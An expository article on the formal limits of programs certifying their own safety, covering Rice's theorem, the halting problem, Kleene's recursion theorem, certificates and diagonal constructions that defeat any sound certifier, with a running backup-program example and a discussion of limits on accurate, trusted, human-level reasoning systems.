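# Formal limits on a program certifying its own safety: Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem and self-verification

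## What it means for a program to certify its own safety

A program certifies its own safety when it produces a claim that it will never do some specified harmful thing, along with grounds for believing the claim. Two branches of mathematical logic bear on whether programs can do this. Computability theory studies what procedures can work out, including about other procedures, and proof theory studies what follows from a set of axioms, including about the axioms themselves.

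Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can answer certain questions about what machines will do. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute, and Martin Löb strengthened Gödel's second theorem in 1955. These results don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. What they rule out depends on the safety claim and how the program supports it.

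### The backup program

Suppose a program copies a user's files to a second disk every night and must never delete an original. Deleting an original is the *forbidden action*, and the program is *safe* if it never does this, whatever files it is given and however long it runs. This is a modest demand, because a program that does nothing meets it, and so does one that makes useless copies.

A program's code is a finite text. Its behaviour is everything it does when run on every possible input, which may be infinite. A *syntactic property* is one that a reader can see directly in the code, such as containing no delete instruction. A *semantic property* depends only on what the program does, so two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out, every computable function has infinitely many programs,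 because a programmer can always pad the code with steps that add a number and then subtract it again. Padding changes a program's syntactic properties but not its semantic ones.

Containing no delete instruction is a different property from never deleting the original. A backup program can contain a delete instruction and still be safe, if the instruction sits behind a condition that never holds. It can also contain no delete instruction and still delete the original, by assembling one from fragments of text as it runs and passing it to the operating system. The syntactic test is still useful if something connects it to behaviour, such as a programming language in which writing the delete instruction is the only way to delete a file.

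Reading a program's whole text does not always settle how it will behave either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that carries over directly. Suppose the backup program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the original if it ever reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and has no hidden code. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test run of practical length.

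### Printed claims and certificates

Consider a program with a single line:

`print("I am safe")`

The claim happens to be true, since the program prints three words and stops. If a second line deleted the original file, the program would print the same words, but they would be false. In both versions the computer carries out the print instruction in the same way, without examining the rest of the code, so printing a message need not depend on whether it is true. This also applies to longer messages and to those reporting that a check took place, because a programmer can write `print("Check passed")` without writing a check.

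The user needs evidence they can test themselves. A *certificate* is finite evidence for a claim, and a terminating procedure can check that evidence. Pérez-Acle's definition uses a fixed verifier V that always stops, and a certificate for program *p* is any finite object *c* for which V accepts the pair (*p*, *c*). For example, an input and a number of steps can certify that a program *does* delete the original. The verifier runs the program on that input, in isolation, for that many steps and checks whether the deletion happens. It is harder to certify that a program *never* deletes the original, because running it for a finite time can't establish this in general. The certificate would then usually be a proof.

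A certificate can come from any source, even an untrusted program, because the user relies on the verifier and not on the supplier. The user still has to trust that the verifier is correct, that the computer runs it faithfully, and that the code the verifier examined is the code that later runs. The *trusted base* is everything unproved that must be correct for a certificate to establish its claim.

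### Decidable and confirmable sets

A set is *decidable* if some procedure always stops and correctly determines whether a given item belongs to it. For example, the set of programs containing no delete instruction is decidable. A set is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never outputs yes for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. Textbooks call such sets recursively enumerable or computably enumerable.

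The unsafe backup programs form a confirmable set. The procedure for confirming them runs the candidate on the first possible input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three, and so on, and answers yes if the candidate ever deletes the original. It eventually answers yes for every unsafe program. If the program is safe, the procedure runs forever, and someone watching it can never rule out that a deletion is still to come.

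Pérez-Acle proves that a set is confirmable exactly when its members, and only its members, have certificates. If they do, a procedure can try every finite object in turn and answer yes at the first one the verifier accepts, though this search may never end. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the set, the number of steps it takes to answer yes is a certificate. The verifier checks it by running the procedure for that many steps, so the check always ends.

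If a set and its complement are both confirmable, the set is decidable, because a program can alternate between the two confirming procedures, and one of them must eventually succeed.

A *certifier* is a program that reads another program's code and may declare it safe. A *sound* certifier never declares an unsafe program safe. A *complete* certifier declares every safe program safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a certifier that declares nothing safe is sound and one that declares everything safe is complete. A certifier with both properties would confirm the set of safe programs. Unsafe programs can already be confirmed as unsafe, so such a certifier would make it possible to decide which programs are safe. For the owner of the files, an unsound certifier is much worse than an incomplete one, because it may let through a program that destroys the originals, while an incomplete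 one turns away some good backup programs.

### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question about programs is whether a given program ever halts on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof. Suppose that a procedure H always halts and correctly determines whether any program *p* halts on any input *x*. Then we can write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* as input and uses H to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, *q* loops forever; if H returns no, *q* halts. If *q* halts when run on its own text, H must have returned no, and if *q* doesn't halt, H must have returned yes. H is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

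The argument assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. It also concerns a single procedure that must be right about every program and every input. For any one program and input there is a correct answer, and people often find it. If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. If a procedure could also confirm every case of a program running forever, running the two side by side would decide halting. So no such procedure exists, and any system of certificates that covers every case of a program running forever also covers some case in which the program halts.

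Most textbooks credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing's machines run forever by design. Turing proved, among other things, that no procedure decides whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene's 1952 book gives the familiar self-referential argument about stopping, and the first published use of the name "halting problem" that Hamkins and Nenu found is in Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think it reasonable to credit Turing, with qualifications, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other. The printing problem is more relevant here because replacing "print the symbol" with "delete the original file" turns it into the question about the backup program.

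Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, used a computer program to verify a proof of the theorem for programs written in a form of LISP. They suggested definitions and intermediate lemmas, and the program checked the steps.

### How a program can use its own code

In the halting proof, somebody hands *q* its own text from outside. Kleene's *recursion theorem* shows that such arguments still work if no program ever receives its own code. A programmer may write any program as if it already had its own complete text available, and a program that behaves accordingly will exist. Kleene stated the theorem in 1938, with little explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*.

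An English sentence shows the trick:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence, including the quotation. The sentence describes one part of itself and gives a rule for rebuilding the rest. Programs that print their own text work the same way, without needing to open the file that stores their code.

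The general proof uses the fact that one can mechanically build a new program by fixing one input of an old one. For any program text *u* that takes two inputs, let *d*(*u*) be the text of the program that runs *u* with *u* itself as the first input and takes the second input from the user. Let *f*(*e*, *x*) be whatever the programmer wants done with a program text *e* and an ordinary input *x*. Write a program *v* that, on inputs *u* and *x*, computes *f*(*d*(*u*), *x*), and take *e* to be *d*(*v*). By the definition of *d*, running *e* on *x* amounts to running *v* on inputs *v* and *x*, which computes *f*(*d*(*v*), *x*). Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, the result is *f*(*e*, *x*), so *e* does what the programmer wanted with its own text.

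A backup program could harmlessly count the characters in its own code and write the total in its log. More ambitiously, it could pass its code to a certifier before touching any file. Pérez-Acle notes that programs can access their own code in any language that can express every computation and has an interpreter, so lack of access is not what limits self-certification.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

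When a certificate is a proof, its worth depends on the axioms and rules it uses. A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, this requires a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and another for deciding whether a step applies a rule correctly. The standard example is *Peano arithmetic* (PA). Its axioms describe how zero, successor, addition and multiplication work for the natural numbers. They also include the principle of induction, by which every natural number has a property if 0 has it and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does. PA can express statements about programs, inputs and runs because these can be encoded as numbers.

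Checking a proof is much easier than finding out whether one exists. Suber warns in *Gödel's Proof* against confusing the two, because a theory of this strength has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof, but usually none for whether a sentence is provable. In the vocabulary above, the set of proofs is decidable and the set of provable sentences is confirmable.

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including both that the backup program is safe and that it is not, so even a correct proof in it is not evidence for anything. Consistency is still a fairly weak guarantee, because a consistent theory can prove false sentences. The user would like a *soundness statement* for the sentence at issue: if the theory proves that the backup program is safe, then the program is safe. "Complete" also has a separate meaning for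 theories. A complete theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language, while a complete certifier declares every safe program safe.

### Three kinds of self-certification

A report that a program "has verified itself" may refer to any of three quite different activities.

In some cases, the program runs a decision procedure on its own code. The backup program, for example, obtains its own text, as the recursion theorem permits, and submits it to a built-in checker meant to answer yes or no for any program. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it halts, and Rice's theorem extends this result to all nontrivial semantic properties. A further difficulty arises if the program's later actions depend on the checker's answer.

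In other cases the program searches for a proof that the logic it relies on is sound. For example, a backup program might carry out an operation only after finding a proof in PA that the operation leaves the originals in place. Its owner may reasonably ask why a proof in PA should be trusted. If the program's justification is to be another proof in PA, of the soundness statement, then Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem limit what it can prove. These limits apply even if the program never tries to decide anything about programs in general.

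A program can also attach a certificate to each output. In the backup example, the program sends every disk command to a small separate checker, with evidence that the command writes only to the second disk. The checker passes on only the commands whose evidence is valid. Each certificate covers a single command and does not guarantee anything about the program's future behaviour. The halting problem and Rice's theorem do not prevent this kind of checking, provided the commands are simple enough for the checker to establish what each one does. The program also does not have to prove anything about PA, because the owner relies on the checker and the rest of the trusted base.

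## Which property, of which programs: Rice's theorem

"This program is safe" is too vague a claim to check. Whoever judges it should first write down the property, precisely enough to settle whether a given run violates it, and then the class of programs that the method behind the claim is supposed to handle. For the backup program, the property might be "never deletes the original, whatever the input", and the class might be this one program, every program in some limited language, or every program that anyone could write. Rice's theorem rules out a decision procedure when the property concerns behaviour and the class contains every program.

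### Statement and proof

A program computes a *partial function*. For each input it either returns a value or runs forever, and where it runs forever the function has no value. For the purposes of Rice's theorem, two programs behave alike, and so share all their semantic properties, if they compute the same partial function. A property is *nontrivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is short:

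> No nontrivial semantic property of programs is decidable.

"Programs" here means all programs in a language that can express every computation. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) deals with the sets of numbers that programs list rather than the functions they compute, but the result has the same form.

The usual proof shows that anyone who could decide such a property could also solve the halting problem. Suppose a procedure D decides the property. Let *z* be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume for now that *z* lacks the property. Since the property is nontrivial, some program *q* has it. Now take any machine *e* and any input *w* for it, and write a new program *r* that does the following on an input *y*:

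1. Simulate *e* on *w*.
2. If the simulation halts, run *q* on *y* and return whatever *q* returns.

If *e* halts on *w*, then *r* finishes its first step and computes the same function as *q*, so it has the property. If *e* runs forever on *w*, then *r* never finishes that step and computes the same function as *z*, so it lacks the property. Running D on the text of *r* would therefore determine whether *e* halts on *w*. This test would always finish, because it only requires writing out *r*, not running it, and D always stops. But no procedure decides halting, so D cannot exist.

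If *z* has the property, we choose a *q* that lacks it. Then *r* has the property exactly when *e* runs forever, which leads to the same contradiction. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the proof in this form and includes this case.

The proof uses the assumption that the property is semantic only once, to infer that *r* has the property from the fact that *r* computes the same function as *q*. This inference fails for syntactic properties, because the text of *r* contains a simulator and differs from the text of *q*.

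### Never deleting the original

The theorem about functions does not quite cover the backup program, because two programs can return the same values on every input while only one of them deletes the original file. Pérez-Acle closes this gap by defining behaviour as a record of what an observer can see, which consists of the visible actions and published values in order, followed by the returned answer if there is one. The record excludes internal steps and timing. The same construction works for properties that depend only on this record.

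For the backup program it needs two lines:

```
simulate machine e on input w, in isolation
delete the original file
```

The simulation has to run in isolation because *e* may contain delete instructions of its own. The simulator must keep track of them without carrying them out, or the original might disappear before the simulation ends. The program is then safe exactly when *e* runs forever on *w*, so a procedure that decided safety would decide halting, which is impossible. It is also impossible for a procedure to confirm every safe program, even without having to identify unsafe ones, because it would then confirm every case of a machine running forever. Pérez-Acle credits the construction to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligent program.

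The same problem arises for a backup program that, unlike this one, does copy files. Suppose the program copies all new files every night, advances the simulation by one step between copies, and deletes the originals if the simulation halts. Its owner gets good backups for as long as *e* keeps running, which may be forever. This example is still contrived, but a method meant to be right about every program has to be right about contrived ones too.

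### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but it leaves open whether a procedure could confirm every program in one of the two groups. For a prohibition, the procedure in the previous section confirms every unsafe program, but the construction above shows that no procedure confirms every safe one. Pérez-Acle's first theorem compares prohibitions with two other requirements that an owner might reasonably impose.

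One of these is confidentiality. Suppose the backup program publishes a log, and a private file contains a secret that is either 0 or 1. The program is confidential if the complete log is the same in both cases. Only the entries and their order count, so an observer cannot distinguish a log that has ended from one that has paused. The other requirement is responsiveness, which means that every request to restore a file eventually gets an answer. There is no deadline, and the answer can be of any quality.

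| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never deletes the original | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same log whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answers every request | No | No |

The "no" for leaks holds even though some leaks are easy to confirm. If the two logs have different entries in the same position, a finite comparison shows it. Leaks are difficult to confirm when one log contains an entry that the other will never have. Consider a program that publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates *e* on *w* and publishes 0 only if the simulation halts. This program leaks exactly when *e* runs forever. Someone comparing the logs then sees an entry in one and none in the other, and can never rule out that the missing entry will still arrive. Compliance is no easier to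 confirm. A program that simulates *e* on *w* and then publishes the secret is confidential exactly when *e* runs forever.

A program that simulates *e* on *w* before answering any request violates the responsiveness requirement exactly when *e* runs forever. A second program meets the requirement exactly when *e* runs forever. When request number *n* arrives, it simulates *e* on *w* for *n* steps, then answers if *e* has not halted and loops forever if it has. If *e* never halts, every request gets an answer, but if *e* halts after *s* steps, every request from number *s* onwards waits forever.

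The usefulness of a record of past behaviour therefore depends on the requirement. An owner who watches for long enough will catch any violation of the deletion requirement, but may never discover that a program has broken a promise to answer every request, because an unanswered request looks the same as a slow one.

### What a finite record can settle

All three requirements fail for related reasons, and Pérez-Acle's second theorem gives a general criterion. A *finite record* is a list of finitely many inputs, each paired with a finite sequence of visible events. A program matches the record if its behaviour on each listed input begins with the events paired with that input. A set of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list finite records such that the set contains exactly the programs that match at least one of them.

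If such a list exists, membership is easy to confirm. A procedure works through the records in turn, running the program on their inputs for longer and longer, and answers yes at the first match. The harder half of the proof, which has two cases, shows that a set without such a list isn't confirmable.

In one case, doing more can take a program out of the set. Suppose *p* is in the set, and *q* visibly does everything *p* does, then does something more that puts it outside. A third program can behave like *p* while silently simulating *e* on *w*, and continue as *q* would if the simulation halts. This third program is in the set exactly when *e* runs forever on *w*, so the set is not confirmable. "Never deletes the original" is not confirmable for this reason, because any program that has not deleted the file so far may still delete it.

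In the other case, membership needs an infinite amount of behaviour. Some program *p* is in the set, but no program that shows only a finite part of *p*'s behaviour is. We can write a program that, on input *n*, first silently simulates *e* on *w* for *n* steps, then behaves like *p* if the simulation has not halted and gives no visible response if it has. If *e* halts on *w*, only finitely many inputs get a visible response, so this program, too, belongs to the set exactly when *e* runs forever on *w*. "Answers every request" falls under this case, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

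A quick test that needs none of these constructions is to check whether a program that runs forever and never does anything visible meets the requirement. Every other program does at least as much as this one, so whichever side it falls on, compliance or violation, is not confirmable, provided that both sides have members. For example, an inert backup program never deletes the original, so nobody can confirm all the safe programs. Because it also answers no requests, nobody can confirm all the unresponsive programs either.

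The criterion has an older counterpart for computed functions, the *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro. By this theorem, if a semantic property is confirmable, a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function has it. A finite part keeps the function's values on finitely many inputs and is undefined everywhere else. Rice came close to this theorem in 1953. He showed that any listable sequence of finite sets defines a confirmable class, made up of every program whose output includes at least one of the sets, and he conjectured that every confirmable class arises this way.

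Rice's own proof of his main theorem also used these classes. He showed that every non-empty confirmable class contains some finite set and every listable set that includes that finite set. Every such class therefore contains the set of all natural numbers. If a property were decidable and nontrivial, the sets with the property and the sets without it would form two non-empty confirmable classes, and the set of all natural numbers would be in both, which is impossible.

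Pérez-Acle advises people who write requirements to phrase them, where possible, so that a visible action by the program establishes compliance. An owner could require that, on a given test folder, the backup program writes a checksum of the original to its log before it writes to any disk. One run is enough to show compliance, and nothing the program does later can undo it. The requirement is still only confirmable, not decidable, because a program that has written nothing so far may or may not be about to comply. It is also a weaker guarantee, because a program can log a correct checksum and then delete the file.

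### The Goldbach program

Pérez-Acle implemented the Goldbach program from the previous section, which deletes the original if it finds a counterexample to the conjecture, and monitored it in runs of 10 steps, 100 steps and so on up to a million. The program passed every time, including the longest run, which checked every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, Pérez-Acle built the same kind of program around the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. The test can detect violations within the steps it monitors, but it provides no information about later ones.

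A certificate of safety for the Goldbach program may still exist, since a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be one, and any such certificate would prove the conjecture. The program remains uncertified because nobody has proved the conjecture, not because of undecidability.

An open problem can play this role only if a program can recognise a counterexample after a finite calculation, as it can for Goldbach's conjecture by trying all the pairs of smaller primes. Pérez-Acle also proposes the Collatz conjecture, which fits less well. It states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A number whose sequence grew forever would be a counterexample, but a program following that sequence would keep computing terms without ever detecting the counterexample. The conjecture could therefore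 be false while the backup program was still safe.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not apply to claims about a program's text. Nor does it apply to "deletes the original within the first thousand steps, on this input", which anyone can decide by running the program in isolation for a thousand steps. This property is not semantic, because two programs can do the same things at different speeds, and one may have the property while the other lacks it. Adding a time limit to a claim always puts it outside the theorem, though checking the claim can take a great deal of computation.

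The theorem also assumes that the class contains every program. Restricting the class can make a property decidable. Pérez-Acle gives the extreme case of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. A checker can tell from a program's text whether it has this form, and every program that does is safe, confidential and responsive.

If we admit only programs that finish on every input, a claim about a fixed, finite list of inputs becomes decidable, because we can run the program on each of them to the end, but claims about all inputs generally remain undecidable. For example, suppose a backup program takes the number of the night as its input. On night *n* it copies the new files, simulates *e* on *w* for *n* steps, and deletes the original if the simulation has halted by then. Every night's run finishes, but determining whether any run will ever delete the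 file is as hard as determining whether *e* halts on *w*. Pérez-Acle uses a program of this kind to make the same point. Rice had already found that, for the sets that programs list, the undecidability survives a restriction to functions that always return a value, and even to the *primitive recursive* functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

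Rice's theorem does not rule out a certifier that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Useful tools work this way. For example, automatic termination provers have handled moderately large pieces of real software, including Windows device drivers, even though termination is undecidable in general.

A sound certifier must miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to it as a list, and the combination would confirm every safe program. How much this matters depends on which programs people submit. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language and applied sound methods that accept a program only on finite evidence. The methods certified 98.2% of the programs for safety, with no errors, and 42.6% of those whose status was known for confidentiality. Programs this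 short have little room for hidden searches, so the figures don't indicate the success rate on real software. They do show that a certifier can handle nearly every program in a particular collection, even though none can handle all programs.

### One fixed program

For any single program, either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether the program is safe. The question is therefore decidable, even if nobody knows which answer is right, as with the Goldbach program. The same holds for any finite collection of programs. For each length *k*, there is a correct table that lists every program of up to *k* characters as safe or unsafe. But no procedure can produce the correct table for every *k*, because anyone could then judge any program by looking it up in the table for its length, which Rice's theorem rules out.

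Showing that a particular program has a property requires a proof, and such proofs can often be found. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes the standard method, which is induction on the number of steps. Suppose a backup program opens the original for reading only, and the operating system deletes files only at the request of a program that holds them open for writing. The statement to prove is "the original exists, and the program does not hold it open for writing". This is true at the start. One then shows, for each instruction in the program, that if the statement is true before the instruction runs, it is true afterwards. The statement therefore holds after any number of steps, on any input, so the program never deletes the original. The paper recommends designing a system so that such a proof is available before anyone deploys it. It adds that some safe programs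 have no proof in a given formal theory.

The difficulty returns when the fixed program runs other programs. Suppose the backup program accepts a script that chooses which files to copy. The scripting language can express every computation, and scripts have full access to the disk. Although the backup program's code never changes, the question "does it delete the original when given script *s*?" is now the general question about arbitrary programs, with *s* as the program. No procedure answers it correctly for every *s*. This is possible because an interpreter, which can run any program it is given, is itself a single finite program.

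Whether the backup program is safe on every input is a separate question, and an easy one here. It isn't safe, because someone could supply a script that consists of a delete instruction. The programmer might then change the interpreter to discard any instruction to delete the original. If scripts can reach the disk only through the interpreter, a single induction shows that the program is safe whatever script it receives, and nobody has to predict what any script will do. So when a program runs code that it downloads, receives or writes for itself, anyone judging a safety claim should find out whether the claim covers all such code or only particular examples, and whether it rests on controlling what the code can do or on predicting what it will do.

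### A common misreading

Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs, and it does not prevent a proof about a specific one. People often conclude from it that nobody can verify a given program. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* is an example. It considers arguments in which one artificial agent examines another's source code to find out how it makes decisions. Because such properties are undecidable for arbitrary programs, the post concludes that an agent could not reliably determine them even for its own code. Commenters pointed out the distinction. One gave the example of a program that consists only of "return 0", which obviously halts. Another mentioned the language Coq, which accepts only programs that halt. A third objected that the same reasoning would make it impossible to establish any property of any program. Rice made the point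 himself in 1953, directly after stating the theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

The commenters' objection also works as a test. An argument is invalid if it would still lead to the conclusion that nobody can verify the program when that program is replaced with one that prints three words and stops. Another sign of an invalid argument is that it moves from a premise about "arbitrary" programs or a "general" method to a conclusion about "this" system without connecting the two. The author could connect them by showing something about the system itself that readers can check, for instance that it runs any code its users supply without controlling what that code does, or that its safety depends on an unsolved mathematical problem.

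The opposite mistake is to believe a claim that a tool can verify any program. If the tool is said to always give an answer, never be wrong, accept every program in a general-purpose language and judge a nontrivial property of behaviour with no time limit, Rice's theorem shows that the claim is false. A working tool must lack at least one of these features, and its supplier should be able to say which. For example, the tool may sometimes report "unknown", accept only programs in a restricted form, or check something in the program's text that usually accompanies safe behaviour.

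## When the program being judged can consult its judge

The backup program can obtain its own text and run a certifier on it, either one its programmer built in or a copy of the one the owner uses. It can then choose its next action based on the result. Anyone judging a safety claim should therefore find out whether the program can run the certifier behind the claim, and what the program does with the result.

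Running the certifier is harmless in itself. Suppose the backup program copies the new files if the certifier declares the program safe, and prints a warning otherwise. It deletes nothing in either case, so it is safe whatever the certifier's answer, and a certifier could establish that without predicting its own output. The difficulty comes from programs that perform the forbidden action because the certifier has declared them safe.

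### A program that deletes only if certified

Take any certifier that relies on certificates, and let V be its verifier, which always stops. The following program uses V and its own text:

```
for c = 0, 1, 2, ...
    if V accepts c as a certificate that this program is safe:
        delete the original file
        stop
```

Here *c* runs through all possible certificates. If V accepts some certificate for this program, *q*, then the search reaches such a certificate after finitely many steps, because every check ends, and *q* deletes the original. The certifier has then certified an unsafe program, so it is not sound. A sound certifier therefore has no certificate for *q*. But then the search never succeeds, so *q* never reaches its delete instruction and is safe.

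We already know that every sound certifier misses infinitely many safe programs. This construction produces one of them mechanically from the certifier's code. The safety of *q*, unlike that of the Goldbach program, does not depend on an unsolved problem, and anyone who accepts that the certifier is sound can prove *q* safe in a few lines. Keeping the certifier's code secret would make *q* harder to write, but the certifier would still miss it.

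### The length of the missed program

The program *q* consists of the verifier's code, the loop around it, and the machinery that gives *q* its own text. Only the verifier's code depends on the certifier. Pérez-Acle concludes that if the verifier is *n* bits long, then in any standard programming language the certifier misses some safe program of *n* + O(1) bits, where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with *n*. In a language where embedding one program's text in another is less efficient, some other computable function of *n* replaces *n* + O(1). So every certifier, however elaborate, misses some safe program that is not vastly longer than itself.

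The same method works for the confidentiality and responsiveness requirements, where it defeats certifiers of violations as well as certifiers of compliance. For confidentiality, the program searches for a certificate that it keeps the secret, and publishes the secret if it finds one. In Pérez-Acle's proof for responsiveness, the program loops forever if it finds a certificate that it answers every request, and answers otherwise. This fails as written, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends, so the program never gets to answer. The proof can be repaired by having the program check only the first *n* candidates when request number *n* arrives. If a certificate existed, the program would then leave every request from some point onwards unanswered, and the certificate would be false. A sound certifier therefore has no such certificate, and the program answers every request.

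Pérez-Acle also built *q* for four simple certifiers, which accept a program under these conditions:

- its text contains no forbidden operation;
- it contains neither loops nor the forbidden operation;
- it halts within 1,000 steps without performing the operation;
- the operation appears only in code that can never run.

None of the four certifiers certified the *q* built for it, and no *q* performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the rest of *q* added 938 to 949 characters. This supposedly small constant is larger than any of the certifiers, so each *q* is about three to sixteen times as long as its certifier. The two lengths become similar only for much longer certifiers.

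These certifiers also fail to certify shorter safe programs for simpler reasons. The first, for example, rejects even a one-line program whose delete instruction can never run. The construction matters more for sophisticated certifiers, where inspection may not reveal any safe program they miss.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a similar construction to argue that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. "Safe" here means that the system never makes a false claim, not that it never does harm. The revised version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), calls this property "accurate" and replaces "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning".

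The systems receive a problem and either answer it or abstain. A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. A group of people *trusts* it if each of them assumes it is accurate, whether because of a proof, testing or a mistake. It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem is that no accurate and trusted system is human-level.

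One of the tasks is to determine whether a program finishes on every input. Let A be the system, and assume for now that A always produces an output and makes no random choices. The "Gödel program" runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program finishes on every input, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it returns 0. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that the program finishes on every input, because that answer would be false. The program therefore always returns 0 and finishes. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this, but A never gives the correct answer.

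A second version drops both assumptions about A. It takes as input a program P and a text T that is supposed to record a run of A:

```
if T is a genuine record of A running on P,
and A's answer in it is "P finishes on every input":
    run P on (P, T)
    return "Not" followed by the result
otherwise:
    return 0
```

Checking a record always ends, even if A itself sometimes runs forever. If A is accurate, the Gödel program finishes on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly answered that P finishes. Suppose there is a record T of A answering that the Gödel program finishes. Given its own text and T as input, the program would have to return "Not" followed by whatever it returns on that same input, which is impossible. The argument also covers systems that make random choices, because any answer A could give would leave a record.

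Panigrahy and Sharan state as a lemma that A can never give this answer, but they don't repeat the assumption that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the lemma fails, because a system that approves every program also approves this one, which then calls itself without end. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

The result holds whether A is a language model, a theorem prover or any other system, as long as other programs can run A or check records of its runs. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each configuration of a program as a state, each step as a move, and halting as the goal. For some planning problems, A abstains even though there is a short proof, assuming A is accurate, that no sequence of moves reaches the goal.

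### Harmful states and probabilities

The safety version of the theorem concerns programs that may enter specified harmful states. The program asks A about itself, enters a harmful state if A declares it harmless, and otherwise behaves harmlessly. The theorem requires that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. If A deleted the original file whenever it ran, for example, every program that called A would be unsafe, whatever it did afterwards. Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same for every nontrivial semantic property, provided that running A does not by itself give a program the property.

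Because A always finishes here, the general theorem also covers the detection of unsafe programs. A backup program can be written to delete the original file unless A reports that it will. An accurate A cannot make that report, so the program deletes the file. The procedure that confirms every unsafe program avoids this problem because it may run forever. A backup program that waited for that procedure to finish would wait forever and delete nothing.

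One way to try to avoid the result is to let the system express uncertainty. In ordinary usage, a weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Panigrahy and Sharan use a stricter requirement, which applies to each program and input separately. If A answers "halts" with probability *p* above zero, the program's own probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same applies to the answer "does not halt".

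The proof then constructs a program that runs A on the program's own text many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. If the comparison finds "halts" more frequent, the program loops forever, and if it finds "halts" less frequent, the program halts. The comparison is wrong about which is more frequent at most 1% of the time. If A answers "halts" exactly half the time, there is no difference to find, and the comparison finishes in at most 10% of runs.

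| Probability *p* that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Probability that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |

A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts", and in that case the program halts with probability at least 0.99. According to the theorem, A abstains with certainty, but the proof rules out only the answer "halts". A could answer "does not halt" in a fifth of its runs and still meet the definition, because the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of one fifth. The proof still shows that A never gives the answer that is almost certainly right.

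### Whether people have an advantage

People's proof that the Gödel program finishes on every input assumes that A is accurate, so the ability that the theorem seems to give them over the system depends on that assumption. Without it, they have proved only that if A is accurate, the program finishes on every input. This conditional statement has a short proof that requires no trust in A, and a machine can check it. A could output the conditional too, if the task allowed answers other than "yes", "no" and "don't know".

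A cannot assume its own accuracy and output the unconditional conclusion that the Gödel program finishes, because the Gödel program would then loop forever. People who trust A can draw this conclusion without causing the loop, because the Gödel program runs A and not them. A second program, given A's accuracy as an extra premise, can also correctly answer that the Gödel program finishes, but we can build another Gödel program around this second program.

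The same construction works on a person. Suppose the backup program sends its own code to an auditor, Alice, and deletes the original if she ever replies that the program is safe. If Alice never sends a false reply, she cannot reply that it is safe, so it is safe. Colleagues who trust Alice can prove this. Alice can follow their proof and reply that if she never sends a false reply, the program is safe, but she cannot drop the condition. If we count only her replies to the program, Alice is accurate and trusted but fails the definition of human-level reasoning.

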